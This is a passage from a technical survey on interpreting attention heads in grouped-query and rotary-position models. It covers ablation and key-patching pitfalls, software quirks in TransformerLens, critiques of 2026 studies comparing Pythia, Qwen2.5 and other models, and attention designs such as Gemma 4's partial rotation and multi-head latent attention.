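This is strong evidence that the listed heads are enough to carry the change in the question through to the answer. It doesn't show how much the layer 9 heads contribute, because Hong and colleagues removed the whole rule-locating set at once, which also includes heads in layers 12 and 14. The circuit has 14 query heads, which use 10 KV heads.

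### Redundant heads and backup heads

Single-head ablations can also understate a head's importance in MHA models. When researchers ablate the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, some later heads that normally contribute little, called backup heads, start to promote the right name.

Backup heads work differently from redundant heads within a group. A backup head responds to the ablation, so it has to be in a later layer, where the ablation has changed its input. All heads in a group are in the same layer and read the same input, so ablating the output of one doesn't change the outputs of the other three.

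To distinguish compensation by backup heads from redundancy within a group, the analyst can ablate a head again while keeping the suspected backup heads at their normal activations. If the effect grows, the backup heads had been compensating. If it stays small, but ablating the whole group has a much larger effect than the sum of the single ablations, the heads in the group are redundant. Both can happen in the same model. Hong and colleagues let later layers respond when they patched single heads, so their small scores for heads 25 and 26 could reflect either.

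Ablating a KV head removes the contributions of all its query heads at once, so none of them can compensate for another's removal. Backup heads in later layers can still compensate for the loss.

Both mechanisms can also occur outside grouped models. Two heads in an MHA layer can learn the same function, and an analyst who ablates them one at a time would also miss it. Shared keys and values are only a reason to check heads in the same group first.

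### How software hides shared keys

Many programs copy the shared keys and values so that every query head seems to have its own. An edit made before the copying affects the whole group, while an edit made afterward to one head's copy affects only that head.

TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, lets analysts read and change activations at named points called hooks. Its documentation page *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention* describes key and value weights that appear to have one matrix per query head. The library stores one matrix per KV head and expands them when a program asks for them. Code that changes the expanded matrices in place would therefore change only a temporary copy and would not affect the model. An ablation with an effect of exactly zero on every prompt is a sign of this mistake.

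For activations, the behaviour depends on a setting. In the source code shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py*, the key hook holds one vector per KV head unless `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` is on, in which case it holds one per query head. The same line of code can thus run two different experiments on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Setting | Entries in the key hook | Changing entry 5 affects |
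|---|---|---|
| Off | 8 | query heads 20 to 23 |
| On | 32 | query head 5 |

With the setting off, an analyst who tries to patch head 5 will patch four other heads instead, without getting an error. Trying to patch head 25 does raise an error, because there are only eight entries.

With the setting on, the edit changes only the chosen head, but that head then has different keys from the rest of its group, which never happens in the trained model. At a single query position, this is usually harmless because some shared key would have produced the same scores. Four heads put four conditions on the key, one score for each, and a key of 128 numbers can normally satisfy them. Each later query position adds four more conditions, so beyond 32 positions such a key generally doesn't exist.

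Editing one copy of a key is still a valid way to test how a particular head uses that key, and is equivalent to changing the head's scores for the token. It doesn't show what would happen if the model had stored a different key, since that would affect every head in the group. To check which experiment the software ran, we can patch one key and see whether the attention patterns of the other heads in the group change. If they don't, the edit reached only one copy.

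### From query-head scores to KV heads

Methods that find important query heads and then intervene on shared keys or values need a rule for combining several head scores into one decision per KV head.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use the strictest rule. Their method, V-Steer, is meant for cases where a user's message conflicts with the system prompt, the developer's instructions that should take priority. For every query head, it calculates how much each part of the prompt contributes to the logit of the token that the model is about to produce. The contribution of token $j$ through head $h$ is

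$$c_j^h = a_{ij}^h\; u^\top W_O^h\, v_j$$

where $i$ is the last position and $u$ is the unembedding vector of that token. If the user's instruction contributes more than the system's by a set margin, V-Steer flags the head. It then multiplies the cached values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25.

Because the query heads in a group share values, V-Steer edits the group's KV head if it flags any of them. Zeng and colleagues call this conservative, since it stops the unwanted signal from passing through any head in the group, but it also changes heads that V-Steer didn't flag. If V-Steer flagged 10% of query heads at random, it would edit 34% of KV heads in a model with four query heads per group ($1 - 0.9^4$) and 57% with eight. The share would be smaller if flagged heads tended to belong to the same groups.

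The edit can also backfire in heads that V-Steer did not flag. Suppose two heads share values and make the following contributions to the logit of a token that follows the user's instruction. The numbers are invented, and the calculation holds attention fixed.

| Head | System, before | User, before | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10.5 + 0.25 = 10.75 |

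The edit slightly lowers the flagged head's support for the unwanted token but more than doubles the other head's, so the group promotes that token more strongly.

In practice, such cases don't seem to dominate. On a benchmark of conflicting instructions, V-Steer raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that followed the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%. The closest measurement of the harm from over-inclusion is a comparison with editing every head, which raised that share to 83.9% but increased the share of answers that degenerated into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. The harm from the rule itself probably lies between these two cases, which makes the rule acceptable for steering a model.

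Selecting a whole group because one of its query heads was flagged is less suitable for claims about what heads do. It would be wrong to report the edited KV heads as the ones that favour the user's instruction, because many of the query heads that share them don't. Go and Park instead add up the scores of a group's heads when they allocate cache memory, so one weak flag isn't enough to select the whole group. But the sum, like a group average, can hide a single important head.

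Research on single heads does not require converting the scores. Zeng and colleagues show that multiplying a token's value by a factor changes a head's output in the same way as multiplying the token's attention weight by that factor without renormalising. An analyst can therefore make the same edit in one query head by changing its weights after the softmax. This is slower because fast attention code never stores the weights. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, steering attention took 24.7 milliseconds per token and V-Steer took 10.4, a difference that matters for a deployed model but rarely for an experiment.

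### Patching keys before or after rotation

Researchers can patch a key in a RoPE model before or after the model rotates it. The result is the same if the replacement comes from the same position in another prompt, because both keys get the same rotation. For instance, when Hong and colleagues swapped the two rules, they replaced the keys position by position, so rotation caused no problem.

The two options differ if a key moves from position $m$ to position $j$. For a query at position $i$, the scores before scaling are

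$$\text{before rotation: } q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_m \qquad\qquad \text{after rotation: } q_i^\top R_{m-i}\, k_m$$

Patching a key from position $m$ into position $j$ before rotation tests how the head would treat the token's content at position $j$. If we patch the key after rotation, the head still scores it as if it were at position $m$.

The two-plane head from the derivation of the score illustrates the size of this error. Suppose the query is at position 101, and we move the key from position 1 to position 100. Patching before rotation gives a score of 4.00, the value for the new distance of 1, while patching after rotation gives 1.66, the value for the original distance of 100. If a key patched after rotation comes from a position after the query, the distance is negative, which the causal mask prevents in normal use.

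If one prompt has a two-token name where the other has a one-token name, every later word is off by one position, which is easy to overlook. Patching rotated keys between matching words then adds an error of one token's rotation, which in Llama 3.1 is a full radian in the fastest plane but less than a millionth of a radian in the slowest. This would disrupt previous-token heads but hardly change content heads, and an analyst could mistake the result for a finding about position. The error cancels if the rotated queries come from the same prompt as the keys and have the same shift, because the score depends only on the difference in position.

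The KV cache normally holds rotated keys, so edits to the cache happen after rotation. To move a cached key from position $m$ to position $j$, we multiply it by $R_{j-m}$, which replaces the rotation for $m$ with the rotation for $j$. In TransformerLens, the key hook comes directly after the multiplication by the key weights, so it holds unrotated keys. Values need no correction, although in later layers they may carry positional information from earlier heads.

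Averages cause a similar problem. Suppose all of a head's keys are identical before rotation. Replacing each one with the average should change nothing. But if we average the rotated keys over $N$ consecutive positions, the average in plane $t$ shrinks to a fraction

$$\left|\frac{\sin(N\theta_t/2)}{N\sin(\theta_t/2)}\right|$$

of the original length. Over 100 positions, this is 0.5% in a plane that turns by 1 radian per token and 96% in a plane that turns by 0.01. The ablation would destroy a previous-token head whose keys carried no information about the tokens at all. Averaging before rotation avoids this, as does averaging over many prompts separately for each position.

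A test can catch these errors. We run the same prompt twice, adding 50 to every position index in the second run, and patch the keys from the second run into the first. Patching before rotation should change nothing beyond rounding error. If the attention patterns change noticeably, the patch happened after rotation.

### What a report of an ablation should state

Readers can interpret an ablation or patching result in a grouped RoPE model only if they know which heads it changed and how. A report should therefore state:

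- the number of query heads and KV heads per layer, and which query heads use each KV head;
- whether the experiment changed queries, keys, values, attention weights or head outputs, and at which token positions;
- for keys and values, whether the edit reached the whole group or one head's copy, with the library version and the relevant settings;
- how the attention of the other heads in the group changed;
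- what replaced the original activation, and for an average, which prompts and positions went into it;
- for queries and keys, whether the replacement happened before or after rotation, and the positions it came from and went to;
- the effect of each head alone, the sum of these effects, the effect of the whole group, and the effect of equally many heads from different groups;
- whether later layers could respond to the change;
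- if the method converted head scores into decisions about KV heads, the rule and the number of heads selected before and after applying it.

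## Judging comparisons between models with different attention designs

Two models with different attention designs usually also differ in training data, tokenizer and prompts. The same ablation code can also remove one query head in one model and seven in the other. A comparison can therefore show a large difference that isn't caused by shared keys or rotation. Two studies from 2026 illustrate the problem, one about KV heads and the other about RoPE.

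### Pythia and Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. The Pythia models have 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and the Qwen models have 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The tasks were indirect object identification, induction and factual recall. For factual recall, Venkatesh used 493 statements with one-token answers, such as "The capital of France is".

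The main measure is the number of heads an analyst has to ablate to cause 80% damage on the task.

| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Induction | 22 and 28 | 2 to 6 |
| Factual recall | up to 135 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that GQA concentrates circuits in fewer heads, and that how hard a model is to interpret depends more on its attention design than on its size.

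### What one ablation removes

According to their published configurations, the Qwen models have 7, 6 and 7 query heads per KV head, from smallest to largest. Zeroing one shared value vector therefore removes six or seven query heads. In the two smaller models, which have only two KV heads per layer, it removes half of the layer's query heads.

Venkatesh mentions this effect, and the published lists of the five highest-scoring heads for indirect object identification are consistent with it:

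| Model | Layer | Query heads | KV head they use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |

In every Qwen model, the top five heads share one KV head and appear in numerical order, whereas in every Pythia model they come from five different layers. If we picked five of the 28 heads in a layer of Qwen2.5-7B at random, the chance that they all shared a KV head would be below 1 in 1,000. Each query head seems to have been given the score of its KV head, so one ablation in Qwen2.5 very probably removed the whole group of query heads that share a KV head.

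On that assumption, we can convert the counts to query heads:

| Task | Query heads removed in Pythia | Query heads removed in Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2 to 5 | 6 or 7 |
| Induction | 22 and 28 | 6 to 42 |
| Factual recall | up to 135 | 6 or 7 |

The range for induction is wide because several of the ablated heads may belong to the same group, and removing a group twice has no further effect. The Qwen figures are also upper limits on the number of heads that matter, since one head in a group could account for all the damage.

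Converting head counts to shares of the total removes the evidence for concentration on indirect object identification and leaves the comparison on induction undecided. The difference on factual recall remains, because 135 heads would be 13% of the total even in the largest Pythia model, while six or seven heads are at most about 2% in any of the Qwen models.

Zeroing the outputs of single query heads in Qwen2.5 and removing blocks of six or seven heads from one layer of Pythia would settle much of this, and both experiments take little compute. If removing some block in Pythia also causes 80% damage, the difference comes from the size of the intervention.

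### Damage to the first layer

In the two larger Qwen models, the heads whose removal most damages indirect object identification are in layer 0. These heads read only token embeddings, so at the last token of a typical prompt, "to", the query contains only that word and a layer-0 head can't select the right name. It could mark a repeated name at an earlier position, which would help later heads. But every later layer depends on layer 0, so removing a quarter or half of that layer's attention may simply break the model.

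The order of operations may make this worse in Qwen2.5. Each layer of Qwen2.5 runs attention before the feed-forward block, so any damage to the output of layer-0 attention also passes through the first feed-forward block. Pythia runs the two in parallel, so its first feed-forward block doesn't read that output. Layer-0 attention could therefore matter more in Qwen2.5 even if no heads shared keys or values.

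Venkatesh reports that the top head for indirect object identification differs from the top head for induction in all six models. This useful check rules out a single head that dominates both tasks, but not general damage to the model, which may need several layer-0 heads to process any text.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide a more suitable test. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit found for task $B$. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap is

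$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose that ablating the circuit for indirect object identification lowers accuracy on that task by 80 points, and ablating the circuits for other tasks lowers that same accuracy by 78 points on average. The gap is only 2 points, so we learn little from the first circuit about how the model completes names.

Li and Subramani measured this gap for six tasks in five models, all of which share KV heads according to their published configurations. For circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the average gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the circuits were found. Ablating these circuits usually did more harm than ablating random sets with the same numbers of heads and feed-forward blocks, so a circuit can pass a random control and still be nearly useless for explaining a given task. Feed-forward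 blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks, so the problem may be less severe for attention heads alone.

Heads in grouped models can pass a specificity test. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* selected 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, and ablating them eliminated retrieval but left arithmetic and recall of learned facts at their normal levels. The layer-0 heads in Qwen2.5 need a comparable test.

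### Differences other than attention

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and prompts. Their developers report about 300 billion training tokens for Pythia and up to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Pythia also rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions, while Qwen2.5 rotates all of them.

The choice of prompts alone can shift a result by many layers. Venkatesh tested factual recall with facts selected for each model and with facts shared by all the models. Changing the facts moved the top head from layer 4 to layer 16 in Pythia-6.9B and from layer 12 to layer 23 in Pythia-1.4B. The shared facts were easier for both models. Comparing models on the same facts is the right choice, but a fact that is easy for one model may be hard for another.

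Venkatesh also reports that factual recall in Qwen2.5 suddenly comes to depend on a single bottleneck above a certain model size, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. The text and tables also disagree in places, giving the number of ablations for Qwen2.5-0.5B as both eight and one. This is the only model below the proposed threshold, so the discrepancy affects the evidence for a change in the number of heads.

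The best evidence for Venkatesh's claim comes from attention patterns. On repeated random tokens, induction scores in the larger Pythia models are spread across many layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the high scores cluster around layers 14 to 20, and Qwen2.5-7B has noticeably fewer high-scoring heads than Pythia-6.9B. Each query head has its own attention pattern, so removing whole groups can't have produced this result. But the evidence covers only two model families, and it places induction in the middle layers, far from the proposed bottleneck in layer 0.

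Grouped models are also arguably easier to study in practice. Qwen2.5-7B has 112 KV heads to search, while Pythia-6.9B has 1,024. Having fewer units makes it easier to find a place to intervene, even if each one contains several query heads. Liu and colleagues benefited from the same reduction in their work on images.

### Retrieval heads and the rotary base

The second study, *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026), tests whether a larger rotary base prevents retrieval heads from forming. Bayram hid a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase in book text of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, then asked all four models for the passphrase, using the same samples for each. A head counts as a retrieval head if, in more than 10% of samples, the token it attends to most at the answer position is part of the hidden passphrase.

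| Model | Design | Base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | MHA | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GQA | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | MHA | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GQA | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The model with the smallest base has the fewest retrieval heads, which is the opposite of what the prevention hypothesis predicts. But Bayram overstates this in saying that the number rises with the base across the four models. OLMo-2 has more retrieval heads than Qwen2.5 despite its smaller base, and nearly twice as many as LLaMA-3.1 with the same base, so other differences between the models evidently matter a great deal. The counts show no clear pattern with key-value sharing either, because the two MHA models have the lowest and highest counts.

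Bayram also checked whether sharing makes whole groups look like retrieval heads. In a separate run, the 58 retrieval heads in Qwen2.5 used 27 KV heads, and the 51 in LLaMA-3.1 used 35. In each model, only one group consisted entirely of retrieval heads. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads are spread across groups.

Only the first half of that conclusion is right. The same numbers of retrieval heads placed at random would use about 47 KV heads in each model, so the real ones are considerably more clustered. Some of this clustering may occur because retrieval heads are common in certain layers. Shuffling the retrieval-head labels within each layer, while keeping the groups fixed, would show how much clustering remains after accounting for this.

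Counting KV heads instead of query heads can also reverse a conclusion about which model's retrieval is more concentrated. In this run, Qwen2.5's retrieval heads make up 7% of its query heads but use 24% of its KV heads, while OLMo-2's figure is 8.5% by either count. Retrieval therefore looks slightly more concentrated in Qwen2.5 if we count query heads, and much less concentrated if we count KV heads.

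### Training checkpoints and head masking

Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 published checkpoints from OLMo-2's training, from 84 billion to 3,859 billion tokens. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens, then rose by a factor of about 3.5 to between 300 and 449, apart from a brief drop to 112.

The earliest checkpoint already has about as many retrieval heads as the released model, where Bayram found between 81 and 95. This doesn't fit well with Bayram's description of retrieval heads as forming abruptly and late. The paper doesn't explain why the released model has so many fewer than the late checkpoints. A fixed threshold can also make a gradual change look sudden if many heads cross it at about the same time. The checkpoints all come from one training run with the same rotary base, so they can't show the base's effect.

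The masking experiment gives clearer evidence that the detected heads matter. Bayram zeroed the outputs of all detected heads, which in Qwen2.5 removed only the selected query heads.

| Model | Heads masked | Accuracy before | Retrieval heads masked | Random other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

This rules out the possibility that removing any 87 or 58 heads would have had the same effect. Bayram didn't test the masked models on other tasks, so it's unclear how specific the damage is. The effect may be smaller in Qwen2.5 because the detector missed some of that model's retrieval heads. A stricter detector, which measures attention from the answer tokens back to the passphrase, found a substantially different set. Of the heads that either detector found, both found 22% in Qwen2.5 and 47% in OLMo-2. The difference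 between the two models is therefore not good evidence about key-value sharing.

### Slow dimensions in retrieval heads

Chiang and Yogatama proposed in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) that the wide range of rotation angles keeps models from using some dimensions. They also found that masking slowly rotating dimensions in retrieval heads harms long-context question answering. Bayram repeated this intervention with more controls, zeroing selected dimensions in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2 on texts of 4,096 tokens, where the unmodified model's accuracy was 1.00.

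| Dimensions zeroed per head, of 128 | Accuracy, slowest dimensions | Accuracy, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions lowered average accuracy to 0.31 but also raised perplexity by about 10%, so the damage was less specific to retrieval.

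This is strong evidence that OLMo-2's retrieval heads need their slow dimensions. Bayram's explanation, that these dimensions encode long-range position, is less convincing. The 32 slowest dimensions form 16 rotary planes, and at a base of 500,000 the fastest of these turns by only about 0.2 radians over 4,096 tokens, so the planes contain almost no information about position at this length. Content matching explains the result better, although the planes may also hold attention sinks.

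Effect sizes are harder to compare between models because they depend on the share of detected heads that are patched. In Mistral-7B, patching slow dimensions in 31% of the detected heads lowered accuracy by 0.005 relative to patching fast dimensions, and patching them in all detected heads lowered it by 0.69. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect grew from 0.045 at 30% coverage to 0.975 at full coverage. Someone who patched 30 heads in every model could easily conclude, wrongly, that some models don't rely on slow dimensions.

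Bayram therefore patched about half of the detected heads in five models, again comparing slow dimensions with fast ones:

| Model | Drop in accuracy | Accuracy when other heads are patched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.585 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The direction is the same in all five models, but the control failed in Mistral-7B, where patching supposedly unrelated heads eliminated retrieval. Bayram attributes this to the detector. With heads chosen by the stricter detector, patching the retrieval heads eliminated retrieval and patching the others had no effect. In a grouped model, a control can also fail if the patch changes the shared keys as well as the queries.

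The sizes of these effects are unreliable. When Bayram repeated the patch with the original detector, the drop in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.925 instead of 0.72. Most of the comparisons use a single random seed, and Bayram sensibly makes no claim about which model depends most on slow dimensions.

Treating heads as independent can produce a false finding. Bayram compared the size of the query weights in retrieval heads and other heads. In LLaMA-2, an ordinary t-test gave a p-value of $7 \times 10^{-6}$. A permutation test that shuffled the retrieval labels within each layer gave 0.43, so the apparent difference came mostly from which layers contain retrieval heads. In OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5, the difference remained significant under the stricter test, but with opposite signs. This reversal may have little to do with retrieval, because the size of the query weights alone is a poor guide to a head's attention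 scores.

### A controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would train models that differ only in the number of KV heads, keeping the training data and its order, the tokenizer, depth, width and number of query heads the same. Each design would need several training runs from different random starting weights, because circuits can differ between runs of the same design.

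Fewer KV heads also mean fewer parameters. With the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, giving every query head its own KV head would add about 25 million parameters per layer, or 805 million in total. Widening the grouped model's feed-forward blocks to make up the difference, as Shazeer did, could move some computation out of attention. Training the grouped model with and without the wider blocks would show whether this matters.

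Matched models of this kind exist, but researchers have mostly compared their quality and efficiency. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes recommendation models with 1 billion parameters and 14 query heads. With 14, 7, 2 and 1 KV heads, their final losses were 3.27, 3.28, 3.28 and 3.27. These models would be good for studying heads because their losses are so close that a difference in circuits would be unlikely to reflect a difference in ability. Ding and colleagues also compared the accuracy, cache size and training efficiency of attention designs at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

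No published study seems to compare circuits in matched language models with and without shared KV heads. The nearest example is *Beyond Uniform Query Distribution*, which compares head outputs in vision transformers. Gu and colleagues ran a matched comparison of position encodings that included head ablations, but in small models trained on artificial tasks.

A study of another way to share keys and values shows why the baseline is necessary. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model that computes all heads' keys and values from one compressed vector per token. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12, and they suggest that the shared vector causes this clustering. But they acknowledge that they trained only one model, with one seed, and had no matched MHA model to compare it with. The five heads have induction scores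 of only 0.19 to 0.25, so a slightly different threshold could also change the pattern.

Converting an existing MHA model to GQA, as Ainslie and colleagues did with T5, takes less compute than training a GQA model from scratch. The original model should receive the same additional training as the converted one, so that the two differ only in the conversion. Each query head keeps its identity, so an analyst can follow it through the change. The comparison shows how sharing alters an existing circuit, but not which circuits would have formed if the model had shared KV heads from the start.

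Averaging the keys of a group takes more care with RoPE. Two heads with identical scores can have opposite keys, which average to zero. Before averaging, researchers should rotate the queries and keys of each head together, plane by plane, so that similar heads have similar keys. A conversion that skips this step could produce new circuits only because training has to make up for the badly averaged keys.

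LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B have different rotary bases, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the base because they also differ in training data, tokenizer and key-value head sharing. Training four versions of one model, with a small or large base and with or without shared key-value heads, would separate the effects of the base and sharing and show whether they interact.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides standard datasets and metrics for locating circuits. The analyst would zero the outputs of individual query heads in every model, using prompts that all the models answer correctly, and plot the damage to performance against the share of heads removed. Whole KV heads should have a separate plot of the same kind. If the grouped model's circuit looks concentrated only in the second plot, the choice to remove whole KV heads explains the result. If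 the grouped model also relies on fewer query heads than the others in the first plot, and those heads pass a specificity test, sharing KV heads probably does concentrate the circuit.

The sample size for a comparison between attention designs is the number of trained models, as in Li's comparison of seven models. Venkatesh's six models come from two families, so adding heads or prompts can't separate the effect of sharing key-value heads from the effects of the other differences between Pythia and Qwen2.5. If sharing has no effect and each design has four independent runs, the chance that all four grouped models rank as more concentrated than all four MHA models is 1 in 70.

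## Adapting the analysis to related attention designs

The methods so far assume that one formula gives the frequency of every rotary plane, that the score is a product of two residual vectors and a matrix, and that keys and values have separate weights. None of these assumptions holds for Gemma 4, Google's 2026 open-weight model family. The settings below for its 31-billion-parameter version come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026).

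| Setting | Local layers | Global layers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 50 | 10 |
| Reach of attention | 1,024 tokens | whole text |
| Query heads | 32 | 32 |
| KV heads | 16 | 4 |
| Head size | 256 | 512 |
| Planes that rotate | 128 of 128 | 64 of 256 |
| Rotary base | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Value weights | separate | same as the key weights |

A group has two query heads in a local layer and eight in a global layer, so any statement about group size has to specify the kind of layer.

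### Dimensions that do not rotate

Partial rotary encoding rotates only some of a head's planes. With the superscript R for the rotated dimensions and N for the others, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{N\top} k_j^{N} + q_i^{R\top} R_{-\Delta}\, k_j^{R}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The first term has a fixed matrix, $W_Q^{N\top} W_K^N$, which an analyst can interpret the same way as in GPT-2. Only the second term needs a separate matrix for each distance.

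Models that rotate only some of each head's dimensions differ in the frequencies they use. Pythia spreads the full range of frequencies over a quarter of each head's dimensions. In Pythia-410m, which has a head size of 64, this gives eight planes, and the slowest takes about 20,000 tokens to complete a turn. Barbero and colleagues' p-RoPE instead keeps the fastest fraction $p$ of the ordinary frequencies and sets the rest to zero. With $p = 0.25$ and the same head size and base, the slowest rotating plane would complete a turn in 47 tokens. In Gemma 4's global layers, which use p-RoPE, it takes about 190 tokens. A long-distance content match in those layers therefore has to use the unrotated dimensions, whereas in Pythia it could also use slow rotary planes.

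p-RoPE is meant to keep content matches reliable in long texts. Besides the Wikipedia comparison above, Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B models on FlanV2, a collection of instructions, and tested other encodings. All of these experiments used texts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Encoding | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| p-RoPE, $p = 0.75$ | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
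| Earlier partial rotary encoding, 75% rotated | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |
| p-RoPE, $p = 0.25$ | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

The gain from p-RoPE is small on Wikipedia and almost nonexistent on FlanV2. Karypis and colleagues also found a small effect in a 217-million-parameter model, where perplexity fell from 18.238 to 18.227. In the table, Gemma 4's setting of p = 0.25 did worse than ordinary RoPE, but Gemma 4 uses it only in global layers. Its local layers still rotate every plane and can supply most of the positional information.

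Analysis code has to identify which dimensions rotate. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which describes software for running these models, Gemma 4 pairs dimension $t$ with dimension $t + d_h/2$ and rotates the first quarter of the pairs. In a global layer, dimensions 0 to 63 and 256 to 319 therefore rotate. Code that takes the first quarter of the dimensions, as it would for Pythia, would select dimensions 0 to 127, half of which don't rotate.

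In plots of vector length by plane, it is also better to show the whole unrotated contribution to the score as one number. The unrotated dimensions allow any invertible change of basis, as in a head without RoPE, so the length in any one unrotated pair is arbitrary.

Bento's measure $\rho$ needs no change, because unrotated dimensions cancel from the difference between the matrices at two distances. Other measures transfer less easily. Li found that in Pythia, the relation between the eigenvalue measure $D$ and directional attention depended on how much of a head's rotary content was directional. In Llama, it depended on the frequencies of that content, and controlling for these reduced a correlation of 0.33 to zero.

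*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tests the rotated and unrotated parts of the attention score separately. The head it examines has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated dimensions, and helps predict closing brackets by attending to the matching opening bracket. With the full score, the matching bracket received the most attention in 17.57% of cases. This fell to 15.27% with the unrotated part alone and 0.041% with the rotated part alone.

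The unrotated part evidently does most of the matching. The rotated part on its own must favour other tokens, because it does worse than choosing at random among at most 80 tokens, which would succeed more than 1% of the time.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the matching bracket's key with the key of a different type of bracket at the same position in another string. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. Position can't explain the drop, because it didn't change. The bracket type may not fully explain it, though, since the new key could also differ in other ways, such as how deeply its bracket was nested.

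### Layers without rotary encoding

Some models use RoPE in some layers and no position encoding in others. Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer repeats a pattern of three local layers followed by one global layer, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) states that only the local layers use RoPE. The model has 52 layers, each with 32 query heads and 2 KV heads, and its local layers have an attention window of 2,048 tokens.

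The 13 global layers are easier to analyse than ordinary RoPE layers, because each head has one QK matrix for all distances and no frequencies to consider. They are also the natural place to look for retrieval heads, because no local head can attend to a passage more than 2,048 tokens back. Several local layers can still pass information along in steps. Searching only the global layers reduces the number of query heads to check from 1,664 to 416, which share 26 KV heads.

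However, assigning roles to heads becomes harder. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the global layers rely on positional information that accumulates from the local layers. A global head can therefore attend by position and still appear perfectly symbolic when we rearrange the vectors entering its layer, so the permutation test also has to rearrange the words of the prompt.

Muse Glimmer also uses gated attention, which usually multiplies a head's output by factors computed from the current token. A head can then attend strongly to a token and still write almost nothing, so attention patterns need to be checked against the output after the gate.

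### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in DeepSeek-V2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations. The model first compresses each token's residual vector into a shorter one, $c_j = W_{DKV}\, x_j$, and computes every head's unrotated keys and values from it. A separate rotary key comes directly from the residual vector, and all heads share it:

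$$k_j^h = \left[\,W_{UK}^h c_j \,;\; R_j W_{KR}\, x_j\,\right], \qquad v_j^h = W_{UV}^h c_j$$

Each head has its own unrotated query $q_i^{N,h}$ and rotary query $q_i^{R,h}$. With $d_r$ for the size of the rotary part, the score is

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{q_i^{N,h\top}\, W_{UK}^h\, c_j + q_i^{R,h\top} R_{-\Delta}\, W_{KR}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h + d_r}}$$

In the published configuration of DeepSeek-V3, the residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, and each layer has 128 heads with $d_h = 128$ and $d_r = 64$. The compressed vector has 512 numbers, so the cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for MHA with the same heads. The published code normalises the compressed vectors, so the first part of the score is only approximately a product of residual vectors and a fixed matrix.

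The number of KV heads in such a layer depends on which of two equivalent ways we write the computation. Counting each head's own key and value matrices gives 128. *LIMINAL* (2025) explains that software can also merge the compressed vector's expansion matrices into the query and output weights. Every head then uses the same vector $c_j$ as both its unrotated key and its value, which is MQA with one large KV head.

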